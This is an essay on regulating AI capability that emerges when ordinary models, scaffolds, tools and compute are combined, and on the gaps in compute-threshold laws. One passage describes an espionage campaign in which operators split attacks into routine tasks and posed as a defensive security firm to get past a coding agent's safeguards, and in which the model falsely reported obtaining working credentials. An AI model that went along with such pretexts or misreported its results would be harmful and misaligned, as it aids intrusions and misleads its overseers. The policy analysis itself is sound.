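# Regulating AI capability that emerges only when harmless components are combined

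## Why rules for single components miss combined capability

A combined capability is something an AI system can do that none of its parts can do alone. The parts are mostly ordinary. Someone takes a model, writes software around it, connects a few tools and runs the result on rented computers, and the suppliers of those parts may not know of one another. Most technology law applies to things that an official can name and examine. An official cannot examine a combined capability until someone has assembled the parts, and by then the system may be running on a private machine.

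In AI research, "emergent" usually has a narrower meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent capabilities as abilities that arise unexpectedly while a model is in training. Combined capability may be expected, but it is awkward for the law because it arises after training, when somebody other than the developer joins the parts.

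### The parts and their names

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust little by little during training as the model gets examples wrong. Training compute is the total arithmetic that training requires, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that sustains 4×10^14 operations a second would take about 230,000 days to perform 8×10^24 of them, while about 2,300 such chips could do it in 100 days.

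Running a finished model also takes computing power, separate from what was used to train it. A user can let the same model work on a problem for a second or an hour without changing its training figure.

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the benefits and risks of open-weight models. Users can host such a model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on a version that no supplier can change or withdraw. They can also remove its safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors, and the developer cannot take the release back.

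A scaffold is the software that lets a model act. On its own, a language model only produces text. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools, and the model returns text that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffold then runs the tool, adds the result to the next message and repeats the process, keeping notes as it goes, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses "scaffolding" more broadly, for all the external resources around a model. For a legal question, it is better to keep scaffold and tools separate, because different people often supply them.

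A tool is any program or service that the model can call through the scaffold. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorted tools by function in *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*. Some let a model perceive its surroundings (internet search, an internal database), some help it reason (a calculator, a simulation, a memory store), and some let it act, for instance by running code, logging in to a website or moving a robotic arm. Nearly all of these tools were in use before anyone connected them to a language model.

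Together, these parts make an agent system, which NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The document requests public comments and imposes no duties. European Union law does not define the term. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model as sufficient to cover agents, but calls the Commission's thinking preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets the omission as deliberate, since the Act regulates systems without specifying their architecture.

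In trade law, an export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments publish lists of items, with technical parameters, that need a licence for some or all destinations. Most unlisted items can be exported without one. Sending a controlled file electronically to a foreign customer can also be an export.

### A running example

Suppose an assembler, perhaps one person or a small firm, downloads an open-weight model that its developer trained with 8×10^24 FLOP. The assembler writes a scaffold and connects it to public network-testing tools, such as a scanner that shows which services a computer exposes and a program that checks those services against a catalogue of known flaws. The assembler then rents computing power by the hour from a cloud company. Suppose also that the finished system can find and exploit weaknesses across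 many networks with little supervision, and that a legislature would want to regulate who may build or hold it.

No supplier has broken the law. The developer used less training compute than the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's extra duties for powerful models begin, and less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a US reporting order that has since been revoked. This is realistic, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that several leading open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 took between 4 and 6×10^24 FLOP to train. If the model's licence counts as open source, the developer is also exempt from the EU's technical documentation duties, though not its copyright duties, according to *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The scanning tools' makers serve a legitimate trade, penetration testing, in which authorised experts attack a network to find its weak points before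 a criminal does. The cloud company sold ordinary machine hours.

Breaking into a stranger's network is a crime in most countries, whatever software the intruder uses. Such laws apply once someone attacks or tries to. It is harder to say whether any rule can apply earlier, while someone is still combining the components.

### Why there is no object to inspect

An official who examines the model alone finds a program that writes text, some of it about computer networks. The scanner is the one security staff ran last year. The scaffold is a loop with some bookkeeping, and the rented processors could also be used to render a film. Careful inspections and accurate reports on each part can still miss the capability that worries the legislature, because that capability depends on how the parts interact.

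*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) mainly criticizes the EU's AI Act for regulating models and systems as discrete artifacts whose risks somebody can identify and attribute to a particular actor. An agent's risks depend on the environment it works in, the tools it can reach and the permissions its operator has granted. NIST's tool experts met the same difficulty when they considered classifying tools by risk. NIST observes that such a classification would depend on deployment conditions as well as on the tool. For example, permission to write files carries different risks inside a trusted code repository than on the open internet.

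Rules for single components can miss combined capability even when every component is a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks any non-public knowledge of how to create biological threats. The other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the interaction between the two could pose serious risks that neither poses alone.

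Inspecting combinations instead of components looks impractical because there are so many. Officials could manage to inspect 50 models, 40 scaffolds and 20 tools, which is 110 components. But someone building a system can combine any model and any scaffold with any selection of the tools. Twenty tools allow about a million selections, so there are roughly two billion possible systems, before counting different settings or amounts of computing power. Almost all of them are useless or uninteresting, but nobody can tell which ones from the component files.

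Timing makes the problem worse because product law usually imposes checks at the factory, the border or the point of sale. In the running example, each part passes its checks separately, and the combination first exists afterwards, on the assembler's rented machine.

Responsibility, control and knowledge are also scattered among participants, so none of them has a complete view of the risk. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. The clearest example is toolmakers, whose products may give an agent much of its ability. But under the AI Act they are neither model providers nor system providers, and the Act relies mainly on contracts to get information from them. A scanner that anyone can download may come with no such contract.

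### Four things a rule can attach to

A legislature that wants to regulate the assembler's system can base its rule on a listed object, a quantity, a purpose or state of knowledge, or a person. Ball and Ramakrishnan use only three categories: models, uses and companies. Objects and quantities should be separate categories because an official can add up a quantity across many objects that are unremarkable on their own.

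A rule triggered by a listed object is the simplest to administer, because an official compares the item with the entry and nobody has to prove what its owner meant to do. But an entry for a combination is hard to write. NIST's description of an agent system is too broad, since it fits a coding assistant or a travel-booking service as well as the assembler's network tool. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of current legal definitions of agentic AI, locates the real risk in engineering decisions about tool access, data permissions and the design of the execution loop. A list could name features like those, but an assembler could change them in an afternoon.

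A legislature can set a threshold in operations, processors, grams or dollars and attach duties above it. Officials can apply the threshold before anyone agrees on what is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the threshold is a proxy, since the law uses proxies all the time, but they object that training compute tracks capability less and less well. Someone must also decide what to count. The assembler's scaffold, scanner and rented hours add nothing to the model's 8×10^24 FLOP, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing training-compute regime attaches an obligation to the computing power used to run a model. A rule could count rented hours instead, but the legislature would have to choose whether to count them per day or per year, and for one account or for all the accounts that one person controls.

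Other rules leave the object legal and base the duty on what someone intends, knows or has reason to suspect. A bank that scans its own network and a thief who scans the bank's may use identical software. This trigger suits combinations fairly well because a purpose describes the whole undertaking, so no one has to specify the parts. But purpose is hard to prove, and in the example the people with the purpose are not the people who supply the components. The scanner's author published it for anyone to use, and the cloud company may know only a name, a payment card and a bill. A declared purpose can also become outdated. The AI Act relies heavily on a system's intended use to decide whether it is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues object that an agent's risks often grow when someone gives it new tools or a new setting, which may have little to do with the purpose its provider declared.

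Finally, a rule can apply to a named company, a class of companies or a type of customer, largely regardless of what they make or buy. This spares officials from having to define a dangerous system, but they must know whom to watch, and someone assembling components with a laptop and a rented server is hard to distinguish from many other people.

Real statutes mix these. An entry on a control list often contains a quantity, and a seller's duty may depend on what the seller knows about a particular customer.

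### Missing the dangerous, burdening the ordinary

Any of these choices can produce a rule that is underinclusive, meaning it misses dangerous combinations, or overinclusive, meaning it burdens ordinary components and the people who use them. *Mind The Gap* finds that existing definitions are both. This can happen when a definition relies on the wrong feature, because it will then cover harmless systems that have the feature and miss harmful ones that lack it.

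A lower compute threshold covers more of the models an assembler could use, but it also imposes duties on more developers. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses the model in the running example. A threshold of 5×10^24 covers that model, along with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI puts at 5.8×10^24. The assembler can still switch to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4.9×10^24 or DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2×10^24, though we can't tell from the FLOP figures whether the system would work as well with either. A threshold of 4×10^24 covers all of these models, but the duties then fall on developers whose users mostly want help with code, letters and translations.

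Purpose-based rules can overreach as badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that contributed to decisions about employment, banking and other services. It defined "decision" so broadly that a small business might have needed both documents to post a job ad on social media.

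How many people a rule burdens depends on where in the chain it applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people download a model, 1,000 of them connect it to network-testing tools, and five of those build something dangerous. A duty on every download burdens 99,995 people who build nothing dangerous. A duty on making the connection burdens only 995 such people, but someone has to find out that each connection exists. If officials learn of half the connections, they should expect to miss two or three of the five dangerous ones.

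The two errors also harm different people and last for different lengths of time. Rules restricting network-testing tools first burden the defenders who use them for a living, but a legislature can repeal those rules. Missing a dangerous combination built on open weights is harder to undo because copies of the weights stay in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act before the evidence is strong may write useless or unnecessary rules, while those who wait may allow serious harm. How serious the dilemma is here depends a good deal on how much ability the scaffold, tools and extra computing power add to a bare model.

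## How much capability comes from combination

It is easy to show on paper that safe components can make a dangerous system, but much harder to measure how much of a real system's ability comes from the combination and how much was already in the model. Researchers who have tried to measure this get rather different answers.

### A proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents each capability as a node in a diagram. A capability can be a model, a tool, a software service or something a person does. Rules connect the nodes, and each rule produces its outputs only when all of its inputs are present. In Spera's worked example, an assistant that books a trip to Paris can book a flight only once it has both a price and a visa check.

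The closure of a set of capabilities, written cl, is everything that someone can reach from that set. To compute it, we apply every rule whose inputs are all in the set, add the outputs, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. The Paris assistant starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and looking up the customer's profile. After five rounds it has all twelve in the diagram, including a discounted package that requires a flight, a hotel and an insurance quote together. The calculation is fast because the work grows only in proportion to the size of the diagram.

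Now mark some capabilities as forbidden, and call a set safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's proof needs only three nodes, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, with a single rule that turns u₁ and u₂ together into f:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe

If every rule had just one input, combining two sets could not add a capability, because anything reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of the two.

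The assembler's network tool fits the same pattern if we treat it as a rule with four inputs: the model, the scaffold, the scanner and the rented computing power. Of the 16 possible subsets of these components, including the empty one, 15 are safe. An official could test every component, pair and trio and still find nothing wrong.

The diagram cannot represent a filter or monitor that makes a system safer, because adding a capability never takes another away. Its rules also apply completely or not at all, whereas a better scanner might only raise an agent's success rate from, say, 20% to 30%.

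Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have long known that rules with joint conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how an intruder can combine minor privileges into a major one. Spera also works for a software company, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the methods, which is a reason to want them adopted. None of this weakens the proof, which a reader can check in a minute, but Spera's interest in adoption matters more for the data.

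Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), at least one step had a joint dependency, meaning it needed several capabilities at once. The interval accounts for sampling error but not labelling mistakes. For ToolBench, a program inferred the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the tasks as a check. Spera planned to repeat the study on two other collections but reported no results from them.

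These were ordinary tasks, so the figure shows that joint dependencies are common when agents use tools, but it doesn't measure how many lead to harm. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on harm, finding that add-on "skills" for agents can produce malicious behaviour together even when each one passes security vetting.

### Why a list of dangerous combinations is out of reach

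A legislature could shorten a published list of dangerous combinations by including only minimal unsafe sets, meaning combinations that become safe if any one component is removed. Spera states that deciding whether a given set belongs on this list is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer scientists expect that no method can solve every large instance of them in a manageable time.

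As stated, the theorem looks mistaken. Spera's own closure calculation can quickly test whether any one set is minimally unsafe. The whole set must be unsafe, and removing any single component must leave a safe set. For the assembler's four components, that takes five fast calculations. Spera's follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), repeats the claim but links it to older research on enumeration, the task of listing all the minimal sets, which is the hard problem.

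The list of minimal unsafe sets can be enormous even when the diagram is small. Suppose a harmful system needs 20 functions and an assembler can choose among three interchangeable tools for each. There are only 60 tools but 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, minimal unsafe sets, and no algorithm can shorten that list. A legislature could still cover all of them in one sentence by prohibiting unlicensed systems that perform all 20 functions. Officials would then need to know which tools perform which function, but they could check any given system without the full list.

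A larger obstacle is that the proof assumes someone has already written down the rules, as Spera did for the Paris trip. Nobody has done this for real components, so someone has to discover the rules by building systems and trying them. Spera leaves open how many observed tasks it would take to learn the rules reliably.

Even if officials tested only systems with one model, one scaffold and two tools, the 50 models, 40 scaffolds and 20 tools counted earlier would give them 380,000 systems to test. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, puts the average cost of a long test run at around $10. At that price, giving each system ten attempts at a single task would cost about $38 million. Each new model would add 7,600 systems, and a system that failed all ten attempts might still succeed with a longer run or a better prompt.

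### What scaffolds and tools add to a model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain benchmark score with an enhancement, such as a web browser, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ of training compute to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Most of the enhancements the paper surveyed had a gain above 5.

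| Enhancement | Gain in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 on some benchmarks | about 0.1% | the same |
| Training a model to answer questions with a web browser | more than 13 | about 0.01% | the same |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
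| An agent scaffold with memory and search, on coding problems | more than 10 | none | about 80 times |

If the assembler's 8×10^24 FLOP model had a gain of 5 on some benchmark, it would perform there like a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold. Its training compute for legal purposes would still be 8×10^24 FLOP.

The estimates are rough and now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's published results instead of running their own experiments. They often looked for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, which gives only a lower bound on the enhancement's benefit. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another, since a calculator helps with arithmetic but little else. Some enhancements also involve further training, so they don't show what a scaffold adds to a fixed model. Since 2023, developers have trained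 step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the models themselves, so a downloaded model already has some of the capability that an assembler once had to add.

More recent comparisons keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, from late 2025, reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that an agent must fix by writing code. Switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI considers the choice of scaffold the most important part of setting up such a test, especially for weaker models. Two models are limited evidence that scaffolds matter more for weaker models. If they do, this would matter for regulation, because assemblers often work with models somewhat behind the best.

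Other results suggest that an elaborate scaffold adds little. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the horizons models reach in commercial coding agents with those they reach in METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. GPT-5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which has copies of the model propose and rate several actions, then carries out the best one.

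Neither commercial product was clearly better. The researcher resampled the results many times to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed its preliminary result. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, often short words or parts of longer ones.) METR acknowledges that its adapted versions of the products were rough, and that people normally use these products interactively, checking in as they work.

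Still, METR compared scaffolds only with each other, not with a model that had no scaffold, which couldn't run a scanner at all. It found that a loop a competent programmer could write in a day does about as well as a commercial product. This is a problem for any rule aimed at sophisticated scaffolds, because an assembler could comply by using a crude one and lose little capability.

Scaffolds may affect cost more than success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares several scaffolds on two models. With the model held fixed, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A scaffold that makes little difference to benchmark success might therefore still determine whether an assembler with a fixed budget can afford a long task.

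### More computing power for the same model

The clearest measured gains come from letting a model work for longer. In a March 2026 study, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on a set of private cyber tasks. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success increased roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so an assembler can get more capability by using more tokens, but must double the budget each time to add about the same number of percentage points.

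AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, estimated the length of the longest cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to about 14. Outside cybersecurity, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%.

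Extra computing power doesn't help with every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that longer runs help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If that is right, combined capability is a bigger problem for network intrusion than for fields where an agent gets weak or no feedback.

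Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so the rest of the system may still matter as models improve. A newer model may need less help from its scaffold and yet make better use of more computing power. It still depends on the scaffold, since AISI had to add software that condensed the history of each run so that the models could keep track of it. AISI says that it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, though models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used the extra budget.

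### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Restricting access makes sense if this capability depends mainly on the model, but achieves much less if an assembler can get similar results from cheap models in a well-designed system.

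Stanislav Fort, writing for the security startup AISLE, argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the lasting advantage lies in the system and the security expertise built into it, more than in the model. Fort gave small, cheap open-weight models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, and reports that the models recovered much of the same analysis. AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion.

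The main objection is that the small models had too much help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review of the sceptics' arguments, points out that AISLE told the models which code to examine and hinted at what to look for. Recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is much easier than finding it in an entire operating system. According to the same review, small models in AISLE's later follow-up rediscovered the simpler of two showcased bugs, in the FreeBSD operating system, but not the harder one, in OpenBSD.

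Another security company, Semgrep, gave models a whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability. *Needles and haystacks* reports the results for three leading commercial models and two open-weight ones, with eight attempts each. None produced a completely correct finding for the OpenBSD flaw. Qwen 3.6-plus, an open-weight model, came closest. It picked out the right function in all eight attempts but ranked it as the main problem only once. The test is evidence against the claim that small models can easily match Mythos, but it doesn't show that expensive models do better than cheap ones.

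The two sides mainly disagree about whether narrowing the search requires a strong model. If ordinary software can divide a large program into pieces and feed each one to a cheap model, a scaffold could replace AISLE's hints. But if choosing where to look takes a strong model's judgement, the hints did the hardest part of the task. Semgrep's test with a simple prompt can't settle this, because its models had very little system around them. Anthropic also used a scaffold rather than the model alone, running Mythos Preview through it about a thousand times in the search that found the OpenBSD flaw, at a total cost of under $20,000.

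Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of them measuring exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so much of the increase could come from spending more on the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked software project, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

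Long attacks give the best evidence that the model matters. AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a harder simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. When AISI ran leading open-weight models on The Last Ones, the best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The open-weight models were further behind on this test than on short, narrow tasks.

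But no model completed The Last Ones until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens. A strong model with a small budget failed, and a weaker model with a large budget stalled partway through. This looks like one of Spera's rules with several inputs. The success can't be divided into percentages between the model and the budget, because removing either one leads to failure. However, some inputs are easier for an assembler to get than others. Anyone can write a basic scaffold or rent more computing power, while very few organisations can train a leading model. That is a fair argument for regulating models first, at least until open-weight models reach the same level.

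### An espionage campaign made of ordinary tasks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state.

The operators built a framework around the coding agent and connected it mostly to open-source penetration testing tools, with little custom malware. They split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and told the model it was doing defensive work for a legitimate security firm. Each request could pass for a routine one from a security tester. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign.

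Anthropic is the only source for these figures. It also reported that the model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Even so, the case shows that harmless actions, like harmless components, can be combined to do harm, and that a safeguard that judges one request at a time can miss the attack.

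Anthropic could reconstruct the campaign because the requests to its model ran through its own servers, which would not have been true of an open-weight model on rented machines.

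## Training compute thresholds and what they leave uncounted

At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than a million AI models. Officials need a way to pick out the dangerous ones to examine, and legislators in the EU, California and New York chose training compute as the criterion. Developers can calculate it, and it is roughly related to what a model can do. But it leaves out nearly everything that someone adds by combining the model with other components, and even for the model alone, how the law treats it can depend on who trained it.

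### Why legislators chose training compute

The choice rests on scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a rough formula for many large language models, C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 19 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (70×10^9) × (19×10^12), or about 8×10^24 FLOP, like the model in the running example.

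With a single compute figure, officials don't need separate limits for a model's size and its data. The figure is also available early, because developers reserve computers before a large training run. A company that can foresee crossing the EU's threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training is still under way and nobody can yet test the finished model's abilities. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

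A high threshold also spares small organisations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite an estimate that training with 10^26 FLOP costs around $100 million. At the end of 2024 they counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none known to be above 10^26.

On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a 10^26 threshold, and asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead of the cost and number of computations. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold.

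### What each law counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can designate models on other grounds. The model's provider (the person or company that develops it and places it on the EU market) must then evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attackers.

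As a general rule, the provider counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and generating private synthetic data, which is training material that a model wrote. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Safety tests, failed experiments and publicly available synthetic data don't count.

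The Commission's guidelines are dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these look like errors, since the Commission's policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no later version. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus, but none of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects the compute threshold.

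California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts) or other material modification. New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act's definition of a frontier model as nearly a copy of California's. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with large revenues.

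The United States also tried to control model weights as exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added an entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters needed a licence to send such weights to many countries, but the entry did not cover published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the entry, and formally removed the entry in November 2026. Even before its removal, the entry could not have covered the assembler's model, which was published and far below the threshold.

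### A modified model with no responsible provider

Suppose a company unconnected with the original developer takes the 8×10^24 FLOP model, trains it with another 2.5×10^24 FLOP and offers the result in the EU. The total is 1.05×10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. The cumulative rule appears to cover this model, because under the Commission's annex, developers who build on existing weights should include the compute that produced them. If the original developer had done the extra training, it would have to notify the Commission.

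The Commission, however, treats an outside company that modifies a model as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here a third is about 2.67×10^24 FLOP, and the modifier used slightly less. The original developer isn't responsible either, because the Commission includes later training in a model's life cycle only if the provider or someone acting for it did the work. So no one has a clear duty to report the modified model, even though it is over the threshold.

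The European Commission sets out what happens when someone substantially modifies a model already above 10^25 FLOP, but it has no express rule for a model that passes that threshold because of the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. As the guidance stands, a modifier whose changes take a model past the threshold probably has no duty to notify. Because the one-third criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still argue that passing the threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

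Small changes to the facts can reverse this result. Suppose the original developer spent 1×10^24 of its 8×10^24 FLOP generating private synthetic data. For a model below 10^25 FLOP, the one-third test counts only the compute that directly updated the parameters, here 7×10^24. A third of that is 2.33×10^24, so the modifier becomes the provider of a model above the threshold, even though it did the same work as before.

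If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22. The modifier has used 75 times that much. A developer that keeps its training compute secret could therefore make other companies responsible for models they would otherwise be free to modify.

The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30%. An honest estimate of 8.1×10^24 FLOP would therefore be acceptable for a model whose true total is 1.05×10^25, which is 5% above the threshold.

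Several modifiers could also work in sequence without any of them passing the one-third mark. If three modifiers each add 30% to the training compute of the model they receive, and each treats that model as the original, the total more than doubles, from 8×10^24 FLOP to 10.4×10^24, 13.5×10^24 and then 17.6×10^24.

The state laws raise a similar question at a much higher compute threshold. Davis Polk interprets both thresholds as including later training applied to an existing model, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered. *More on SB 53* points out that California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model but does not make clear whether this applies when an outsider modifies it. The uncertainty makes no difference for the model in the running example, which would need another 9.2×10^25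 FLOP, more than eleven times the original amount, to reach 10^26.

### Four ways to gain capability below the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines and before either state law existed. They support compute thresholds but identify four techniques that let a developer get more capability from less training compute. Later rules have closed some of the gaps these techniques create, but not all.

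| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement above about 15% of original compute | Count it above 15% | Counts, but an outside modifier is usually responsible only above one third | Counts |
| Model reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover models with a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | Teacher's training does not count | No rule on distillation |
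| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the threshold to match the saving | Earlier training counts, but there is no adjustment for the saving | Later training counts, but there is no adjustment for the saving |
| Inference | 100 to 1,000 times more computing power in use replaces about 100 times in training | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | Use after deployment does not count | Does not count |

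The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law in which a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2% reduction in loss to be the smallest improvement that would stand out from chance. Achieving it requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144, a 14.4% increase, which they rounded up to 15%. The Commission bases its one-third criterion on an expectation that a modification of that size will cause a significant change, but offers no comparable calculation. The modifier in the example increased compute by 31%, so Pistillo and Villalobos would count all of the added compute.

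But a detectable improvement in average prediction is a poor measure of danger, because a modifier might teach a model one harmful skill and leave its average loss almost unchanged. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original training compute. For the assembler's model, 1% would be 8×10^22 FLOP, far below either cut-off. Counting every modification would also be burdensome, since Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

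Several techniques reuse existing models to train new ones. In knowledge distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In kickstarting, a trained agent demonstrates a task to a student that can eventually surpass it. In one experiment, the student matched the performance of an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation uses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning.

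The overall estimate of a tenfold saving is rough. Some of the evidence compares model sizes instead of training compute. One set of distillation experiments found a 60% saving, or only 2.5 times less compute, while a model called MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher.

Under EU rules, developers count the computing power a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the much larger amount used to train the teacher. New York briefly had a stricter rule. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original bill covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed that bill in December 2025, but the March 2026 amendment removed the distillation clause and the requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute.

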